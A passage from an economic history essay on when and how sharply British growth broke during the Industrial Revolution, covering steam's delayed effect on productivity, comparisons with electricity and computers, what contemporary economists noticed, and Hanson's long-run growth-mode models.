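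As a check, they compare the date with estimates of income per person, which grew faster after 1812 than before. The model also predicts how quickly growth should approach its final rate. The yearly coefficient is 0.979 from farm employment and 0.997 from British income, which they consider a very close match. But half the remaining gap in growth disappears in about 33 years with the first coefficient and about 230 years with the second.

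The occupational records are a bigger problem. In the model everyone works in farming until 1812, but Keibek estimates that only 37 per cent of men in England and Wales did so in 1817. The method also dates the start of modern growth in Belgium to 1900, although Belgium was one of the first countries on the Continent to industrialize. The British date is close to the 1822 break in income per person, but given these failures it adds little independent support.

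### The order of the breaks

The table brings together the main dates. Growth rates are per year unless it says otherwise.

| Measure | When it turned | Size of the change | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | 1754 or about 1760 | From about 7 a year to 500 by the 1840s | Sharp, but partly a change in patenting |
| Macroinventions | No single date | From one every 40 years in 1700 to three every 4 years around 1800 | Gradual |
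| Cotton yarn | 1781 | 3.1 to 7.9% | Sharp |
| Iron | 1790 | 1.7 to 8.1% | Sharp |
| Industrial output | 1773–81 | 0.67 to 2.66% | A jump, then a climb until the 1840s |
| Total output | 1781 | 0.60 to 2.04% | A jump, then a climb until the 1850s |
| Coal output | 1836 | 2.2 to 4.0% | Fairly sharp |
| Coal relative to other energy | No clear break | About 1.5% before 1700, 1.6% after | Gradual |
| Share of people in towns | After 1800 | 27.5% in 1801 to about half in 1851 | Gradual, then faster |
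| Men's employment in industry | Seventeenth century | 28 to 42% of men | Spread over a century |
| Productivity | About 1600 and 1810 | 0 to 2%, then 5%, a decade | Two steps, imposed by the model |
| Income per person | 1663 and 1822 | 0.03 to 0.84%, and later 0.27 to 1.03% | Significant if trends are fixed |
| Real wages | About 1810, or some decades later | From stagnation to lasting growth | Depends on the wage series |

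From the mid-eighteenth century, breaks appear in a rough sequence, first in invention, then in particular industries, and then in national productivity, income per person and wages. A new machine first changes the industry that uses it. It affects national productivity only once that industry has grown large or other industries have found uses for the technology. Population growth then absorbs part of the gain before it reaches average income, and a growing supply of workers holds down wages. The break in total output came before the one in productivity because output also rises when more people work.

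The order of the later breaks is the least certain. The breaks in productivity and income per person are only about a decade apart, too close to establish which came first. Whether the break in wages came last depends on which wage series is right.

The seventeenth-century acceleration followed a different order. Productivity, industrial employment and income per person all rose decades before patents did, so a wave of patented machines did not start that earlier growth.

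## The delay between invention and national productivity

Watt patented his steam engine in 1769, twelve years before growth in total output began to rise, but steam added almost nothing to British productivity until the 1830s. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2004) estimates that it added most after 1850. People who expect new technologies to change economies gradually often cite delays like this one, although a delayed effect can still arrive suddenly.

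Economists call steam, electricity and computing general-purpose technologies. Such a technology starts with a lot of room for improvement, and people eventually use it widely, for many purposes and in combination with many other inventions.

### From Newcomen to high pressure

Newcomen's engine filled a cylinder with steam and then sprayed in cold water to condense it. This left a partial vacuum, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down. Each stroke cooled the cylinder, and reheating it wasted fuel. The engine burned about 30 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour (the work of one horsepower for one hour). Watt's engine condensed the steam in a separate vessel and needed 12.5 pounds. High-pressure engines cut this to 5 pounds by the mid-nineteenth century and 2 by the early twentieth.

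Satchell, Gill and Bogart (2017), in *ArcGIS shapefile of the Steam Engines in Britain, 1706-1804*, worked from a list of 2,268 engines, most of them small. The table gives John Kanefsky's estimates, reproduced by Crafts, of the power that these and later engines provided. Costs are in the prices of the time. They are for a textile mill near cheap coal, except the 1760 cost, which is for a Newcomen pump at a mine.

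| Year | Steam horsepower | Water horsepower | Steam's share of steam, water and wind power | Yearly cost of one steam horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | 6% | £33.50 |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | 21% | £20.40 |
| 1830 | 165,000 | 165,000 | 47% | £20.40 |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | 90% | £8.00 |
| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | 98% | £4.00 (in 1910) |

Steam power grew sevenfold between 1760 and 1800, but Britain still added more water power than steam power in those forty years.

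### Why steam took so long

Early engines used so much fuel that they were worth using mainly at coal mines. High-pressure engines saved fuel, and engineers developed them first in Cornwall, where coal was expensive. Lancashire mill owners had cheap coal, so they had less reason to save it. Their machinery also needed smoother motion than a mine pump did. They did not find high pressure worthwhile until after the invention of the Lancashire boiler in the early 1840s.

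Steam also had to compete with water power. *Comparative Costs of Leading British Steam Models in Relation to Water Power*, a conference paper, puts the yearly cost of an engine of Watt's type at £24–25 per horsepower, somewhat above Crafts's figure. Compound engines, which use the same steam in more than one cylinder, had brought the cost just below £15 by the 1840s, but water was still cheaper. However, factories that used water power had to be where the terrain and climate suited it, as Rosenberg and Trajtenberg point out for the United States in *A General Purpose Technology at Work*. Mill owners had more reason to pay for steam once the good river sites were taken.

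Old equipment lasted a long time. Suppose a low-pressure engine costs £4 a year per horsepower in interest and depreciation, and a high-pressure engine costs £5 but saves £3 of coal. Someone building a new mill would choose high pressure and be £2 a year better off per horsepower. Someone who already owns a working low-pressure engine, and cannot sell it, would pay £5 to save £3, so they would do better to wait until the old engine wears out.

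Some uses of steam power needed other inventions first. A steamship crossed the Atlantic under continuous steam in 1838, but ships of that period burned about 10 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, and the coal took up space that could have held cargo. In 1870 steamships were still uneconomic on voyages of more than about 3,500 miles. More efficient engines and cheap steel for lighter hulls made voyages from Britain to the Far East profitable by the 1890s.

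Finally, steam was confined to a small part of the economy. Steam engines made up only about 1.5 per cent of Britain's capital stock in 1830. As late as 1870, mining and cotton used almost half of all steam power, while farms and most services used hardly any.

### How much steam added to growth

Crafts used growth accounting but separated steam from other capital. In his calculation, steam raises output per worker because each worker has more steam power and because that power becomes cheaper to supply:

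steam's contribution = steam's share of income × growth of steam power per worker + yearly saving from cheaper power as a share of GDP

Between 1760 and 1800, income from steam engines was about 0.1 per cent of national income, and steam horsepower per worker grew by 4.3 per cent a year. Multiplying the two gives a contribution of 0.004 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker. Cheaper steam power also saved resources worth about 0.2 per cent of GDP over the forty years, which adds 0.005 points a year. The total is about 0.01 points a year, which raises output per worker by less than half a per cent in forty years.

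Between 1870 and 1910, horsepower per worker grew slightly more slowly, by 3.9 per cent a year, but income from engines was a larger share of national income, at 2.2 per cent. The growth in horsepower per worker therefore added 0.09 percentage points to annual productivity growth. The yearly cost of one horsepower fell from £7.90 to £4.00 in 1900 prices. Across 9.66 million horsepower, this saved £37.7 million, or 1.84 per cent of GDP, which added another 0.05 points a year when spread over the 40 years. Steam power per worker had grown by about 4 or 5 per cent a year in every period since 1760, so its effect on the economy increased mainly because steam had become a larger part of it.

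Crafts made similar calculations for railways and steamships. The contributions to growth in output per worker are in percentage points a year.

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Steamships | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | – | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

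The length of the lag depends heavily on which invention it is measured from. Crafts puts it at about 80 years from Watt, but it would be nearly 140 years from Newcomen. Railways, which account for most of the peak, were contributing 0.16 points within twenty years of the opening of the Liverpool and Manchester line.

Crafts warns against explaining nineteenth-century growth mainly by steam, though steam's effect was not trivial. His growth accounts imply that output per worker grew by just under 0.4 per cent a year in 1780–1831 and about 1.15 per cent a year in 1831–73. On his figures, steam accounts for roughly a quarter of growth in the later period and more than a third of the increase in the growth rate between the two periods.

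These figures do not measure how much slower growth would have been without steam, because investors would have put their money into something else. The economic historian Robert Fogel therefore argued that only the saving from cheaper or better services should count. That would reduce steam's contribution in 1850–70 from 0.41 to 0.21 points, but it would still peak then.

Crafts also left out any improvements that steam made possible in other industries. These were probably small before 1850, because inventors had designed the main textile machines for other sources of power, and canals already served Birmingham and Manchester. They may have been larger after 1850. The Corliss engine, which reached Britain in 1861, ran more steadily and used less fuel, and Rosenberg and Trajtenberg argue that it helped factories to grow and cluster in cities. Counting these improvements would probably raise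 the late peak.

Steam contributed little before 1830, which makes it harder to accept Bouscasse and colleagues' suggestion that steam was the main reason land became less important from 1760. They could still be right if most of the change came after 1830. Coal burned for heat may also have mattered more at first than coal burned in engines.

### Why cotton machinery spread faster

Growth in cotton yarn more than doubled in 1781, only twelve years after Arkwright patented the water frame. Nuvolari (2004), in *The Making of Steam Power Technology*, notes that early mechanization generally came before steam power. Spinners worked the first jennies by hand, and water wheels drove Arkwright's frames, so both machines could be used before engines improved. Each also did one job in one industry, where it immediately saved a great deal of labour.

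Cotton's rapid growth also helped new methods spread. Output that grows by 7.2 per cent a year doubles in ten years. If capacity grows at the same rate, at least half of it is always less than ten years old, even if nobody scraps a machine. Old equipment therefore slowed the spread of new methods much less in cotton than it would have in an industry that was hardly growing. But cotton was too small for its rapid mechanization to transform national output.

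### Electricity and computers

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The remark became known as Solow's paradox. Paul David offered an explanation in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) by comparing computers with electricity, which had also taken decades to raise productivity.

David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, returned to the comparison with electrification. Edison introduced central generating stations in 1881, but at the end of the 1880s electric motors provided less than 0.5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share was about 5 per cent in 1899 and 11 per cent in 1904, and did not pass 50 per cent until around 1920.

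*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes what factories had to change. In a typical steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long metal shafts hung from the ceiling, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows beneath the shafts, and all the shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were in use. At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts. Later they gave each group of machines its own motor, and eventually they gave one to each machine. This saved energy, but Devine thinks the improvements in factory organization that came with it mattered more.

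Output per hour in American manufacturing grew by 1.1 per cent a year between 1909 and 1919, then 5.6 per cent a year in the following decade, according to an index that Devine reproduces. David found that the faster productivity growth of the 1920s was strongly associated with the spread of motors for individual machines. This supports his explanation, although factories were also changing in other ways, such as adopting assembly lines.

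David also points out that a cost-saving technology raises productivity growth most after more than half of producers have adopted it. Adoption usually follows an S-shaped curve, which is steepest at the halfway point. As total costs fall, the same saving becomes a larger proportion of what remains, so productivity growth peaks later. If the new method halves costs and the S-curve is symmetrical, productivity grows fastest when the method accounts for about 59 per cent of output.

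Computers were far from that point when Solow made his remark. They provided 0.56 per cent of the services of American business equipment in 1979, 4.9 per cent in 1985 and 13.8 per cent in 1990. Yet Crafts cites estimates that computers, software and telecommunications equipment added 0.68 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth in 1974–90, already more than steam's peak of 0.41, and 1.79 points in 1996–2001. Statisticians had adjusted computer prices for quality improvements, which they could not do for steam engines, but removing that adjustment would lower the first figure only to about 0.5, still above steam's peak. In *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (2001), Crafts had also found a relatively large contribution before 1995, and he later suggested that the real paradox was that people had expected so much.

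#### The productivity J-curve

Some of the delay may come from how statisticians measure output. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that firms adopting a general-purpose technology must also invest in training and new ways of working, and that national accounts do not record much of this investment as output. They call the pattern the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity first dips and then rises.

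Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit a year. It assigns ten of them to redesign its work around computers, so output falls to 90. The accounts include all 100 workers but not the value of the new way of working, so measured productivity falls by 10 per cent. The next year everyone returns to production and output rises to 120. Measured productivity rises by a third, although part of the increase is a return on the previous year's unrecorded investment. The omission makes the improvement look later and sharper than it was.

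### Have the lags become shorter?

Crafts puts the lag at about 80 years for steam and 40 for electricity. American productivity growth sped up about 25 years after the first microprocessor, but about 50 years after the first electronic computers. Only the 25-year figure suggests that lags are steadily shortening, and three cases with flexible starting dates cannot establish a trend.

Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied a much larger sample of 15 technologies in 166 countries in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010). They estimated that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention, with shorter lags for newer technologies. This is better evidence that adoption now starts sooner, but it does not show that the gap between first adoption and a large effect on national productivity has shrunk by as much.

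Falling prices probably explain some of the difference in delay between technologies, because a technology that becomes cheap quickly can have an early effect regardless of when it was invented. The cost of steam power hardly fell between 1800 and 1830, but it fell by about 3.5 per cent a year in real terms in 1850–70, when steam contributed most to productivity growth. David reports that the real price of electricity fell by 1.3 per cent a year in 1892–1902 but by 10 per cent a year in 1912–20, just before the surge in manufacturing productivity. For computer services, he cites a fall of 7.9 per cent a year in 1987–93.

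### Delay and smoothing

Suppose a new technology raises productivity by 20 per cent wherever people adopt it, and productivity would otherwise grow by 0.5 per cent a year. In both cases below, half the economy has adopted the technology 60 years after its invention. The growth rates are in per cent a year and ignore compounding.

| Years after invention | Sudden adoption | Productivity growth | Slow adoption | Productivity growth |
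|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | None | 0.5 | None | 0.5 |
| 10–55 | None | 0.5 | Rises to 45% | 0.7 |
| 55–65 | Rises to 100% | 2.5 | Rises to 55% | 0.7 |
| 65–110 | Complete | 0.5 | Rises to 100% | 0.7 |

The average delay is 60 years whether adoption is sudden or slow. With sudden adoption, growth is five times its normal rate for a decade. With slow adoption, it rises by only 0.2 percentage points, which would be hard to see in annual data. A long lag is therefore poor evidence that a transition will be gradual. Knowing how far apart in time different users adopt the technology is more useful.

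National adoption can follow this slow curve even if every industry adopts quickly. If ten industries of equal size switch completely one after another, each within ten years, national adoption follows exactly the same path. National productivity growth barely changes, even though every industry goes through its own revolution.

Only some of the causes of steam's delay also make its effect gradual. If all potential users are waiting for the same missing part, such as a better boiler, they may all adopt steam soon after that part becomes available. Long-lived equipment, however, spreads adoption out. If engines last 25 years, their ages are evenly spread, and owners replace them only when they wear out, a better engine takes 25 years to displace the old ones, even if every owner wants it immediately. Local differences in coal prices and water supply also lead people to adopt steam at different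 times.

Industries adopted steam one after another. Mines had steam pumps from 1712, cotton mills began to use steam in the 1780s, railways spread in the 1830s and 1840s, and most long-distance shipping switched to steam after 1870. Some of these changes were abrupt. Railway capital per worker, for example, grew by 22.8 per cent a year between 1830 and 1850. But because the changes were spread over more than a century, steam's total contribution took decades to reach its peak.

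Electricity in American factories was closer to the sudden case, with about forty years of modest effects and then a surge. But David cites estimates that productivity in the whole American economy grew by about 1.4 per cent a year in both 1890–1929 and 1929–66. Averages over such long periods could hide a decade-long surge, but they show no lasting break like the one in manufacturing.

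## What people at the time noticed

Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo all lived through part of the Industrial Revolution, but none of them described it. When they wrote the founding works of economics, steam was adding almost nothing to British productivity. Wrigley's *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution* argues that they also dismissed the possibility of such a transformation. Wrigley thinks an ordinary person in the 1790s would have known about the revolution in France but would have been astonished to hear of one at home.

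Some historians take this silence as a sign that not much was happening. North (1981), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, suggests that the economists missed the Industrial Revolution because its importance lies more in historians' analyses than in the events. Population, cities and incomes had all been growing before 1750, and Newcomen's engines had been pumping out mines for decades before Watt improved them. Farming employed more and more people, so it did not look like a declining industry. Mokyr replies that it is "simply and patently false" that contemporaries were unaware. But people who noticed new machines, or a new kind of society, may not have realized that the whole economy was growing faster, and those who did may not have expected it to last.

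### Smith thought growth was speeding up

The historian Richard Koebner argued in 1959 that Adam Smith had not foreseen the Industrial Revolution. The economist Charles Kindleberger agreed and complained that Smith "should have known about" it (quoted in Rothschild 2020, *Adam Smith*). In *What Industrial Revolution?*, Kennedy (2005) also finds no sign that Smith was aware of it, even though James Watt worked in Glasgow University's instrument workshop from 1756 to 1765 and Smith was a professor at the university for most of that time.

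Smith's failure to notice is largely excusable given the dates. *The Wealth of Nations* came out in 1776, seven years after Watt and Arkwright took out their patents and five years before the breaks in cotton yarn and total output. Smith published additions to the book in 1784, but Rothschild notes that they were almost entirely about overseas commerce, his main interest. He could hardly have recognized a new trend by then, because growth had been faster for only three years and a war had just ended.

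Adam Smith wrote in Book I of *The Wealth of Nations* that England's wealth had been advancing "faster and faster" since the reign of Henry VIII. He had no figures for output, so he relied partly on interest rates. The legal maximum had fallen from 10 per cent under Henry to 5 per cent under Queen Anne, and the government had recently borrowed at 3 per cent. Smith reasoned that as a country accumulates capital, its owners compete harder for good investments and accept lower returns. This is weak evidence of faster growth, because interest rates also fall when lending becomes safer, as Smith recognized. But his conclusion resembles the modern finding that productivity growth began around 1600.

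Smith also noticed that technology was improving. He claimed that the price of watches might have fallen by as much as 95 per cent in a century. Morgan Kelly and Cormac Ó Gráda tested this claim using the values of more than 3,200 stolen watches in London trial records from 1685 to 1810. According to the summary in Equitable Growth's *Adam Smith, Watch Prices, and the Industrial Revolution*, real prices fell steadily by 1.3 per cent a year. That compounds to a fall of 73 per cent over a century, so Smith exaggerated, but he was right that a complicated product had become much cheaper well before the cotton mills.

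Smith expected growth to end when a country had acquired the "full complement of riches" that its soil, climate and position allowed, and he thought wages and profits would then be low. But he doubted that any country had reached this point. He thought Holland was close, and that China's laws and institutions had stopped its growth before that point. Wrigley is right that Smith believed in a limit, but Smith gave no reason to think that England would reach it soon.

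### Malthus and Ricardo expected land to run short

The best-known argument in Malthus's *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798) is that an unchecked population tends to grow geometrically while food supplies can at best grow arithmetically (Wrigley 2003). In his illustration, every 25 years the population doubles while the food supply rises by its starting amount. After a century there would be sixteen times as many people and only five times as much food, so hunger, disease or fewer births would have to limit population growth long before then.

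In editions from 1803 onward, Malthus put more weight on people's ability to marry later and have fewer children, which could keep wages above bare subsistence. He still did not expect technology to outrun population indefinitely. This was a reasonable reading of his time, when the population was growing quickly and real wages were stagnant.

Ricardo explained how a shortage of land would stop growth even if people kept saving and investing. Suppose a farm labourer needs 10 bushels of wheat a year to live and grows 15 on the worst land in use, which leaves 5 for the farmer's profit. As the population grows, farmers have to cultivate poorer land, where a labourer grows only 11 bushels and the farmer's profit falls to 1. Farmers on better land make no more than this, because they compete for that land until the landlord gets the difference as rent. Manufacturers' profits fall too, because more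 expensive food forces them to pay higher money wages. Eventually profits are too low to justify investing, and the economy stops growing, a condition economists called the stationary state.

This prediction failed quickly. North reports that rents fell by half as a share of national income in the decades after Ricardo wrote. But Ricardo had not thought Britain was bound to reach the limit soon. Imported grain could postpone it, and *The Classical Theory of Economic Growth* describes foreign trade as the only effective escape in his system. This was partly why he opposed the corn laws, which restricted grain imports.

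#### The chapter on machinery

Ricardo added a chapter on machinery to the 1821 edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. In it, he withdrew his earlier opinion that machinery benefits every class and gave an example to show how it could harm workers.

A capitalist has £20,000, with £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 for wages. His workers produce goods worth £15,000 a year, which replaces the wages and leaves a profit of £2,000. One year he has half of them build a machine instead. He ends the year with a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500. He is as rich as before, but after he takes his usual £2,000 from the goods, only £5,500 is left for next year's wages, so he employs fewer than half as many people. He has no reason to care, as long as the machine brings in the same profit.

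Ricardo concluded that workers' fear of machinery was not simply prejudice or error. He also thought higher profits could lead to more saving, which would eventually create new jobs. He warned that his example exaggerated the danger by supposing that people discover a machine suddenly and use it widely at once. In reality, he wrote, "these discoveries are gradual" and mostly affect how people invest new savings.

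Ricardo's sentence supports the gradual view, but only weakly. He gave no evidence about how fast machines had spread, and he was trying to reassure readers who might otherwise want to discourage the use of machinery.

### Mill expected progress and still saw a limit

By 1848 John Stuart Mill could see much more of the change. He wrote in *Principles of Political Economy* that the stationary state, in which growth ends, was always close, but that "the goal itself flies before us". He thought rich countries would soon reach it if they stopped improving their methods and stopped sending capital abroad. Since they kept doing both, he did not say when growth would end. He did not dread the stationary state, because he thought a society with a stable population and a fairer distribution of wealth would be better than one in which everyone was struggling to get ahead.

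Elsewhere in the book, Mill wrote that scientific knowledge was advancing faster than in any previous age, and that people were turning it into practical inventions more quickly. His best example was the electric telegraph, which was invented within a few years of the theory behind it. He expected many more labour-saving inventions and saw room for "an indefinite increase of capital and production".

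Yet he doubted whether the machines invented so far had lightened anybody's daily work. He thought they had mostly allowed a larger population to live "the same life of drudgery and imprisonment", while manufacturers made fortunes and the middle classes became more comfortable. His description resembles the post-Malthusian regime of growth theory, but it was probably too gloomy for 1848, because income per person had been growing much faster since the 1820s.

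### Witnesses to the new industries

People who worked in trade and industry, or wrote about them, were much more impressed. In 1814 the Scottish merchant and statistician Patrick Colquhoun wrote that nobody could consider the progress of British manufactures over the past thirty years "without wonder and astonishment". He singled out steam engines and the machinery used for wool and cotton. The period he described began in about 1784, close to when statistical tests find a break in industrial output. A year later Robert Owen, who ran a large cotton mill in Scotland, wrote that manufacturing was giving the country's inhabitants "a new character" and credited it with a rapid increase in the wealth and population of the British Empire. Mokyr quotes both men to argue against the claim that nobody noticed.

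Many workers noticed the change because machines threatened their jobs. Maneschi writes that the public marvelled at machinery while large parts of the working class feared it. Maneschi also mentions the Luddites, who destroyed machines, and riots by people who had lost work to mechanization. Novelists mostly began writing about factory life later, in the 1840s. Mokyr thinks earlier references are rare because the new industries were concentrated in a few regions. Jane Austen, for example, lived mostly in the south of England, far from the cotton towns.

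By the 1830s, writers were studying factories in detail. Charles Babbage published a book on the principles of machinery and manufacturing in 1832, and Andrew Ure published one in praise of the factory system in 1835. Baines made the clearest statement that the change was sudden in *History of the Cotton Manufacture in Great Britain*, also from 1835. He thought the "suddenness" of cotton's growth was unparalleled in the history of industry, and that its machines had revolutionized manufacturing as much as printing had revolutionized literature. In sixty years, British manufacturers had gone from using about 3 million pounds of raw cotton a year to 280 million, which is growth of nearly 8 per cent a year, or a doubling about every nine years. The population of Lancashire had risen from 297,400 in 1750 to 1,336,854 in 1831. However, Baines was describing one industry and its home county, so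 his figures don't measure how fast Britain as a whole was growing.

French observers also stressed the machines. Adolphe Blanqui, who had toured Britain in 1823, later gave a chapter of his history of economics to the "economic revolution" that he thought Watt and Arkwright had caused. Styles points out that he defined this revolution by just two machines, the steam engine and the spinning machine. Blanqui wrote that they had overturned the old commercial system and created new social questions almost at the same moment. He was describing a sudden change in technology and society rather than a jump in national growth.

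#### Macaulay's forecast

The historian and politician Thomas Macaulay came closest to writing about national growth. In an 1830 essay that Econlib reprints, he attacked the poet Robert Southey, who believed that ordinary people had been happier before the Reformation and that the country was heading for ruin. Macaulay imagined Britain in 1930 with 50 million people, better fed and housed than in his own day, and with machines "constructed on principles yet undiscovered" in every house. He expected many readers to think this insane, and said he was not making a prophecy. His population figure was close to the actual one, since Britain and Ireland together had about 49 million people in 1931.

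Macaulay argued from public finance, one of the few subjects for which long runs of national figures existed. In 1783 statesmen despaired at a debt of £240 million. He thought the country had since grown so much that, if it had borrowed nothing more, it could have repaid that sum several times over by 1830, with lighter taxes than it had actually paid. He was sure that England had become almost continuously richer since 1790, despite a long war.

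Macaulay recognized growth, but he didn't claim it had recently sped up. He thought society naturally improved, and that people in every age failed to expect it because they assumed the conditions they grew up with were permanent. He also overestimated the growth, reckoning that the nation's population had risen tenfold and its wealth a hundredfold, which would make the average person ten times as rich. Broadberry's estimates imply that output per person rose less than fourfold even between the 1270s and 1830.

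### Why the economists missed it

One explanation is that the change was too slow to see. This fits average income, which rose only about 14 per cent over a typical thirty years in the second half of the eighteenth century. Bad harvests and wars could easily hide a gain of that size. Smith and Malthus published their main works before income per person began to grow quickly, and Ricardo died in 1823, about a year after the break that Crafts and Mills found. All three were wrong about future living standards, but they had not overlooked a large rise in their own time. The explanation does not fit cotton, because many people noticed its growth.

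People at the time also had no statistics on the whole economy. Britain held its first census in 1801, and as late as 1780 the writer Richard Price was arguing that England's population had fallen since 1688, when it had grown. If educated people could disagree about whether the population was rising or falling, they had little chance of detecting a change in the growth of output. Baines could measure cotton because all of it came from abroad and customs officers recorded it. Nobody kept similar records of bread, housing or domestic service.

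Wrigley prefers a third explanation, that the economists had a good theory which implied limits to growth. Before coal, almost everything people made depended on land. More cloth required more pasture for sheep, and more iron required more woodland for charcoal. In a column for VoxEU, he notes that making iron with charcoal on the scale of the mid-nineteenth century would have required covering all of Britain with trees. In *The classical economists* (2016), he adds that Smith, Malthus and Ricardo knew England had advanced greatly over the previous two centuries. They still expected growth to lose momentum, as it always had before.

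Coal was removing this limit while they wrote. Wrigley's own figures imply that it supplied 61 per cent of the energy used in England and Wales in the 1750s and 79 per cent in the first decade of the nineteenth century. He replies that coal at first provided only heat. Until engineers developed an effective steam engine, mechanical work still came mostly from people and animals, which needed food and fodder. This defends Smith better than Ricardo, who published when steam was already an important source of power. But Ricardo's argument was mainly about food, which coal could not produce.

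Only the first explanation supports a gradual reading of the Industrial Revolution, and it does so mainly for average income. People who lacked statistics or held a mistaken theory could miss a sudden change as easily as a slow one. Suppose growth in income per person suddenly rose from 0.3 to 1 per cent a year. Incomes would be only about 7 per cent higher after ten years than without the rise, and about 15 per cent higher after twenty. Nobody could observe what incomes would have been otherwise, and even a statistician with modern annual data might need decades to confirm the break. The economists' silence is therefore poor evidence against a sharp change in growth. Colquhoun and Baines were astonished by industries that were still a small part of the economy, so their reaction is equally poor evidence that growth changed sharply.

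Even with better figures, people could still expect growth to reach a limit. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons calculated that British coal consumption was growing by about 3.5 per cent a year, doubling every twenty years. At that rate, he calculated, Britain would need more than 2,600 million tons a year by 1961, about thirty times as much as in 1861. He concluded that coal would become too expensive to mine and that the country's rapid progress could not last. Jevons had measured the growth, so neither its slowness nor a lack of data can explain why he expected it to end. He was right about coal, since British output peaked at 287 million tons in 1913, but the economy kept growing with other fuels and more efficient engines.

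## Measuring the transition in doublings instead of years

Coal consumption that doubles every twenty years, as in Jevons's figures, grows 32-fold in a century. World output in the farming era took about 900 years to double, so it grew by about 8 per cent in an average century. A hundred-year transition is therefore slow by industrial standards but quick by farming standards. Output growing at 3 per cent a year would double about four times during the transition, while the old farming economy would have grown too little for most people to notice.

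Growth rates in different eras differ by a factor of about a hundred, so a comparison in years alone mostly shows that everything used to be slower. Counting in doublings corrects for this, although the result depends on whether one uses the old economy's doubling time or the new one's. Calendar years are still the right unit for some purposes, such as judging the effect on workers, because a weaver who loses his trade has the same number of working years left whatever the growth rate.

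### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson described human history as a few growth modes, each with a constant doubling time. Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the human trajectory* credits him as the first to study output instead of population over such a long span.

Hanson's May 2000 revision uses 54 estimates of world output from 2 million BC onwards, most of them compiled by Brad DeLong. DeLong started from existing population estimates and inferred early output per person from how fast the population was growing. To allow for new goods, DeLong (1998) also added an extra fourfold increase in output per person since 1800, "somewhat arbitrarily" in his own words. Spread evenly over two centuries, this adds about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth in the industrial era and nothing to earlier growth. AI Impacts judged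 the series plausible in *Historical economic growth trends* but did not analyse it in depth, and DeLong (2026) still calls his long-run figures guesses in *Econ 210a :: Why the Agrarian Age Stayed Poor*. For dates before 10,000 BC, Hanson substituted two newer population estimates: about 10,000 people in 2 million BC and half a million in 750,000 BC.

His first model adds four quantities, each growing at its own constant rate. The slowest-growing one is the largest at first, and each faster one eventually overtakes the slower ones.

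| Mode | Doubling time | When it became the largest |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 |

This sum fits the estimates with an average error of 1.8 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the best single hyperbolic curve. But Hanson found the 58-year mode hard to interpret. He thought it appeared only because the switch from farming to industry was slower than a simple sum of the farming and industry modes would allow.

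His second model drops that mode and lets the sharpness of each switch vary. It combines an old mode, x, and a new one, y, as follows:

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, C is the simple sum of the two modes. When a is very large, C is the larger of the two, and the economy switches to the new mode the moment it becomes larger. When a is close to 0, both modes influence growth for a very long time. Suppose the new mode is a tenth as large as the old one. Its share of influence over the growth rate is 9 per cent if a is 1, 0.4 per cent if a is 2.4, and 45 per cent if a is 0.094.

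The last two values are Hanson's estimates, 2.4 for the switch to farming and 0.094 for the switch to industry. The doubling times in this model are 224,000 years for hunting, 909 for farming and 6.3 for industry. He offered an economic explanation for the difference in sharpness. Farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, so farming replaced hunting. But better farming freed workers for industry, and farms adopted industrial technology, so the two grew together for longer.

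The second model fits only slightly better than the first, with a squared error 8.5 per cent smaller for the same number of free parameters. It also did worse in Hanson's own test. Using only data up to 1900, the sum of four exponentials predicted that world output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and the second model predicted 22-fold, while output in DeLong's series grew 37-fold. Hanson preferred the second model anyway. David Roodman, in a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, objected that Hanson, like most writers on the subject, had no systematic way of measuring how well a model fits.

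The December 2000 version gives the same account of the two transitions, but in it Hanson writes that the world "could" see a further mode within a century, where in May he had written "will likely". Holden Karnofsky quotes the December wording in *A note on historical economic growth*. The December abstract also gives the next doubling time in days, while the May abstract gave it in weeks.

### How long the fitted transitions last

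Hanson did not state how many years each switch took, but his formula implies an answer. The growth rate of C is a weighted average of the growth rates of the two modes. The new mode's weight, w, is:

w = y^a / (x^a + y^a)

It follows that w / (1 − w) = (y/x)^a. Since y/x grows at the difference between the two growth rates, this ratio grows at a times that difference. When the weight is 10 per cent the ratio is 1/9, and when the weight is 90 per cent it is 9, which is 81 times as large. The time between those two points is therefore:

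duration = ln(81) / (a × difference in growth rates)

Industry's doubling time of 6.3 years corresponds to a growth rate of 0.110 a year, and farming's 909 years to 0.0008, a difference of 0.109. With the parameter *a* at 0.094, the switch takes about 430 years, but it would take 40 if *a* were 1.

| | Hunting to farming | Farming to industry |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 2,400 years | 430 years |
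| In doublings of the old mode | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| In doublings of the new mode | 2.7 | 68 |

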